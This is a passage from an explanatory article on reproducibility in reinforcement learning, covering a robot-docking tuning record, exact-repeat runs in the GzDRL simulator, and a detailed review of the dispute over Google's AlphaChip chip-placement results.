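| 4 | Collision penalty starts at 1 and reaches 10 halfway through training | The robot needed practice near furniture | 6 | Docked cleanly in five runs |

The rest fits in a second table:

| Entry | Docking robot |
|---|---|
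| Task metric | Share of 200 trials in which the robot docks within 2,000 steps and touches nothing |
| Search space | Learning rate 0.00003 to 0.003, entropy coefficient 0.0001 to 0.03, λ 0.90 to 0.99; γ fixed at 0.999 and the reward at version 4 |
| Trials run | 20 while adjusting the reward, 90 in the search (30 random configurations with three seeds each), 10 in the final test |
| Trials discarded | 6 early runs with a faulty contact sensor; none because of a low score |
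| Seeds | 1 to 6 for the reward, 101 to 103 for the search, 201 to 210 for the final test |
| Stopping rule | For the search, 30 configurations. For the reward, none: the team stopped when the driving looked right |
| Code version | Commit 4f2a91c (an identifier for the exact state of the code), simulator 3.2, one workstation |
| Result | 0.91 in the search, 0.84 on the test seeds |
| Competing method | SAC with reward version 4, 30 configurations with three seeds each, 10 test runs; 0.80 on the test seeds |

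A paper that described only the final configuration would report ten runs, a score of 0.84 and a lead of 0.04 over SAC. The tuning record also shows that the team did 126 runs with PPO and that the winning configuration's score fell by 0.07 on new seeds. Readers who want a faster robot can use the record to see what happened when the team raised the time penalty.

The record also weakens the comparison with SAC. Both algorithms had the same search budget, but the team had already used 20 runs to fit the reward to PPO. Nobody adjusted the reward for SAC, which might explain PPO's whole lead.

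### What a record costs and what conferences ask for

Most of this takes little time or computation. A program can automatically save the settings, seed, code version and score of every run. Someone has to write down the reason for each change, which might take two minutes, and should do so before seeing the result. The ten test runs are the only extra training and make up about 8% of the total.

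Publishing a tuning record can be harder than keeping one. A company may not want competitors to know what it tried, and a result reported with 126 runs looks less impressive than one reported with only ten. A team that reports every run is at a disadvantage unless reviewers expect the same of everyone.

McFadden and colleagues recommend reporting at least the algorithm settings, network design, optimiser settings, and training details such as the length of training and the number of parallel environments. They also ask for at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists what existing deep learning checklists recommend, including hyperparameters, data and software versions, and data preparation steps. A team could report everything on both lists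 and still leave out its rejected trials.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, goes somewhat further. In its 2025 checklist, it asked authors whether they had given the hyperparameters and explained how they chose them, whether they had reported error bars, and how much computing each experiment took. It also told authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. That comes close to asking for the tuning budget, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason, and they didn't have to list reward versions or discarded runs. An author could truthfully write "we chose the learning rate by grid search and used additional computing for preliminary experiments" without revealing whether that meant five runs or 5,000.

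### Repeating a run and confirming a finding

With a good enough record, another team can rerun the training and get the same number. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) achieved this exactly in *GzDRL* with Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Usually the learning program and Gazebo run separately and exchange messages, so an action can arrive several simulation steps late, and the delay varies. *GzDRL* puts both in a single program, so each action takes effect at the next step.

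They then trained PPO to make a simulated drone hover, with 500,000 steps per run:

| Five runs with | Final return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same seed | 18.43 | 0.00 |
| Different seeds | 18.08 | 1.27 |

The five same-seed runs matched at every saved point in training, including the network weights, so they count as a single run when judging how well PPO learns to hover. Treating them as five independent results would give a confidence interval of zero width around 18.43. The runs with different seeds give a 95% interval of about 16.5 to 19.7, which is a fairer estimate of what the next seed would produce.

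Even that interval covers only one source of variation. Haridevan and colleagues kept the environment's own seed, the drone's physical properties and the hardware fixed in all ten runs. So the result doesn't show that another computer would produce the same weights, or that PPO would do as well with a heavier drone.

Afzaal and colleagues describe three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means following the same procedure again. Results reproducibility means that an independent, closely matched study gets the same results, and inferential reproducibility means that independent work leads to the same conclusion. Haridevan and colleagues' same-seed runs are an unusually strict case of methods reproducibility. Another team would have to train PPO on new seeds, preferably with their own code and a different drone, to confirm that it can learn to hover.

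Exact repetition is still useful because it lets a programmer track down a bug and shows that the published code produced the published number.

Many systems can't repeat a run even with the same seed, because GPUs do many calculations in parallel and tiny rounding differences can grow during training. The problem was severe in Google's software for arranging the parts of a computer chip, which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested. They published a first assessment in 2023 and a peer-reviewed sequel, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in 2025. They found that training could succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same seed, machine and chip design. In three successful runs with one seed, signals on the finished chip arrived late by a total of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. Recording the seed is not enough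 for such a system, so the team also has to report how often training failed and how much the successful runs varied.

### Questions to ask in order

The entries in the record suggest a series of questions for any published result:

1. What did the team want, and did it measure that separately from the reward?
2. Could an outsider rebuild the task and the final configuration?
3. How many configurations and runs did each method get, including the ones its authors discarded?
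4. Did the chosen configuration keep its score on runs that played no part in choosing it?
5. If someone else failed to get the result, did they test the same method under the conditions the original claim covered?
6. Which part of the claim have independent results confirmed?

Checking in this order saves effort. If the reward measures the wrong thing, running 100 seeds won't make the result valid, and if outsiders can't rebuild the method, a failed replication is hard to interpret. The dispute over Google's chip design software is a good test case because both sides have published detailed arguments.

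### What Google's agent learned from

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning method for placing macros, the large blocks on a chip, such as memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on every important measure. It also outperformed, they reported, RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually tightens the rule for keeping them. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

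The agent places one macro at a time. Another program then positions the small components in clusters, and the agent receives a reward equal to minus the "proxy cost" of the layout. In the form that Cheng and colleagues used, the cost is:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength estimates how much wire the chip needs, density how crowded its components are, and congestion how crowded its wiring is. Google's released code sets the density weight to 1.0 by default. Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 on the advice of a Google engineer.

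The choice of density weight matters when people compare scores. The best example run that Google published for Ariane, an open-source processor, had a wirelength of 0.098, a density of 0.511 and a congestion of 0.868. Its cost is 0.787 with the lower weight and 1.043 with the default. The weight can also change which layout has the lower cost. In the 2025 test on the same design, annealing had a cost of 0.750 and AlphaChip 0.761, but AlphaChip's layout was less dense. AlphaChip's layout would have the lower cost if the density weight were above about 1.2, although each method would probably have produced a different layout if it had been run with that weight.

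The proxy cost is a substitute for the task metrics designers care about, which are the finished chip's wiring, power use, area and timing. Designers can measure these only after slow commercial software has completed the layout. Google's paper did report such measurements, so it passes the first question. It is less clear whether a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking on the final measurements. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wiring and 0.32 for power, but below 0.1 for both measures of timing.

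Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, had already objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 assessment because it covered a single design in an old manufacturing process and excluded every layout with a cost of 0.9 or more, which was most of them. The second objection is reasonable, because looking only at good layouts weakens any correlation. The low correlations show that the cost is a poor guide for choosing among good layouts, but it may still help to avoid bad ones.

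### What outsiders could not rebuild

Google released code in January 2022, seven months after the paper appeared. According to The Register (2023), an author correction in March 2022 added a link to some of it. The release still left gaps:

- Google's main results used blocks from its own TPU chips, which remain private, as do the 20 blocks on which it pre-trained the agent.
- Two functions, one that calculates the proxy cost and one that positions the small components, came only as compiled programs. Cheng and colleagues had to work out what they did and write their own versions.
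- The code differs from the paper in places. For example, the paper describes linking components by the number of registers between them, while the code counts only direct connections.
- Before training, Google used a rough layout from commercial software to group the small components. Goldie and colleagues say that they documented this step in June 2022, a year after publication.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argues in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues reply that anyone can inspect every line of the learning method. They say they compiled the two functions for speed, and still supply the one that positions the small components only so that others can reproduce the published method exactly. They add that a second Google team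 reproduced the *Nature* results before the code was released, first with the original code and then with its own.

Both descriptions can be accurate. An outsider could run the method on a new design, but couldn't check the paper's numbers for TPU blocks. The second Google team had access to those blocks, so its check counts as a replication, but outsiders can't examine it.

### The 2023 assessment and Google's reply

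In their first assessment, Cheng and colleagues compared the released code with human experts, annealing and other placement programs on six test cases. They concluded that human experts and annealing usually did better than Google's method, Communications of the ACM reported.

Goldie and colleagues say the test did not use their method. Their main objection is that Cheng and colleagues trained the agent from scratch on each chip, whereas Google had pre-trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours. Learning from earlier chips was the point of the method, and Google had already presented it that way in its preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Goldie and colleagues compare the test to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go.

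Goldie and colleagues also object that the test used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. In all four cases with published training curves, the agent had not finished learning. The test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's used processes below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. Google engineers had recommended adjusting the cost weights for the older manufacturing processes, but Goldie and colleagues say nobody did.

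Some of these objections concern instructions that Google had published, and others concern things it had kept to itself:

| Detail | What Google had published | What the 2023 test did |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The procedure and the number of blocks, but not the blocks or the trained agent | Trained from scratch |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| GPUs | 16 in the paper, up to 8 in a 2022 follow-up | 8 |
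| Length of training | 200 rounds suggested with the code | 200 rounds |
| Cost weights for older processes | No published values; advice from engineers | Not adjusted for each process, according to Goldie and colleagues |
| Cost calculation | A compiled program | Rebuilt by the testers |

The number of collecting processes is the clearest case of published information that the testers did not follow. Pre-training is a mixed case. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because Google's code had no scripts for it. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the same program on several chips, which the code always allowed. So the testers could have pre-trained an agent on their own chips but could not have recreated Google's agent.

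How much this matters depends on what pre-training does. In Google's experiment on Ariane, an agent trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained agent reached in six. This suggests that an agent without pre-training mainly needs more time, at least on that design. A document released with Google's code in January 2022 stated that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. The testers could reasonably rely on that statement, but it didn't justify a conclusion about the pre-trained method.

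The critics' data were also incomplete. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed 45-nanometre designs behind the 2023 results and never received them. The 12-nanometre designs were proprietary. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't regenerate the exact inputs of their first study, because the program that grouped the components gave different groups each time it ran.

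### The second test

For the 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues changed most of what Google had criticised. They used the pre-trained agent that Google had released in August 2024, raised the number of collecting processes to 256 and doubled training to 400 rounds. They added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's own version of Ariane. They still used eight GPUs, but with the same batch size as in Google's paper. They also improved their annealing program, which now periodically copies its best layouts and continues from them.

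On Google's Ariane, the agent reached a lower cost than the best run Google had published, which is good evidence that the testers were using the software correctly. These are some of the proxy costs, where lower is better:

| Design | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane, Google's 7 nm version | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| The same, four copies joined together | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 0.908 | 0.808 |
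| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.825 | 0.683 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 1.108 | 1.175 |

Annealing had the lowest cost in six of the nine main test cases. Reinforcement learning had the lowest in the other three, which were all versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. On the finished chips, annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better total timing in at least five. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six cases with large designs.

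Annealing also took far less computing. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting a GPU as ten processors, and annealing used about 900. AlphaChip's figure leaves out pre-training, although a company could use the same pre-training for many chip designs.

The table has only one result per method and design, and some of the differences in cost are too small to mean much. When Cheng and colleagues repeated runs on another version of Ariane, both methods had a standard deviation of 0.010, about the size of annealing's lead on Google's Ariane. Annealing's lead on BlackParrot is at least ten times larger, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain it. Annealing also had a clear advantage in the repeated runs, averaging 0.926 over ten runs against the agent's 0.949 over nine. But that agent was trained from scratch, which Google does not accept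 as its method.

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues reported that giving Google's software a rough layout from a commercial program reduced wirelength by up to 10%, which suggested that some of the agent's success came from that program. Goldie and colleagues called the experiment contrived and reported no such benefit in their own test. Cheng and colleagues didn't find the benefit in their second test either, in 2025, when they used a newer version of the code, longer training and a different process.

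Pre-training had mixed results. On the four joined copies of Ariane, training from scratch failed in every attempt, while Google's pre-trained agent succeeded. On the single designs, training from scratch took about as long as starting from a pre-trained agent, whereas Google had reported a fivefold difference. When Cheng and colleagues tried to pre-train their own agent on more varied sets of layouts, training often failed. They leave open whether more computing would have fixed this.

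### What *Nature* decided

Goldie and colleagues give this account of the journal's actions. In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note saying that it was investigating the paper, and it began a second round of peer review. The review finished in April 2024, and an editor told the team that little needed correcting. In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum with further details of the method and removed the note. A commentary in the same issue as the paper had introduced the work and urged others to replicate it, but the commentary's author retracted that commentary.

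The journal's decision supports the integrity of the original report. It doesn't establish how AlphaChip compares with annealing on designs outside the paper. Cheng and colleagues' larger test came out more than a year later.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Google's best argument is that it uses AlphaChip layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues say that three generations of TPU contain them, 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, and that an Arm-based processor contains another seven. Google has little reason to put inferior layouts into such expensive products. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and to those of another by 15 to 1, with four ties. However, pre-training on TPU blocks may help most on new TPU blocks, and no outside group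 has been able to test that.

The critics' main point is that the paper presented its method as an advance over annealing and RePlAce in general, not just for TPUs. Outsiders can test that claim only on public designs. When they tested it with Google's own pre-trained agent, annealing usually found layouts that scored better on the cost function, with a small fraction of the computing. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims from outside the original team, and that the code and data were still not fully available. There seems to have been no comparable test since.

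Both groups have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues created AlphaChip, and Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov co-wrote one of the two studies his analysis relies on and works for a company that sells competing software.

This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that AlphaChip produces layouts good enough for Google to manufacture. The claim that it beats well-run annealing on chips in general has failed on most of the public designs tested, with MemPool Group as a partial exception. The evidence for its advantage on TPU blocks consists of Google's own statements and tests that outsiders can't inspect.

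Patrick Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself. Google has published results for Ariane and for designs from a 2015 placement contest, but the newer 7-nanometre designs would be a better test. If Google's engineers ran AlphaChip on them with their own choice of pre-training, computing power and cost weights, nobody could say that the testers had used it wrongly. They would need to fix the weights before seeing annealing's layouts and report every run, because on some of these designs the gap between AlphaChip and annealing is no larger than the variation between runs.
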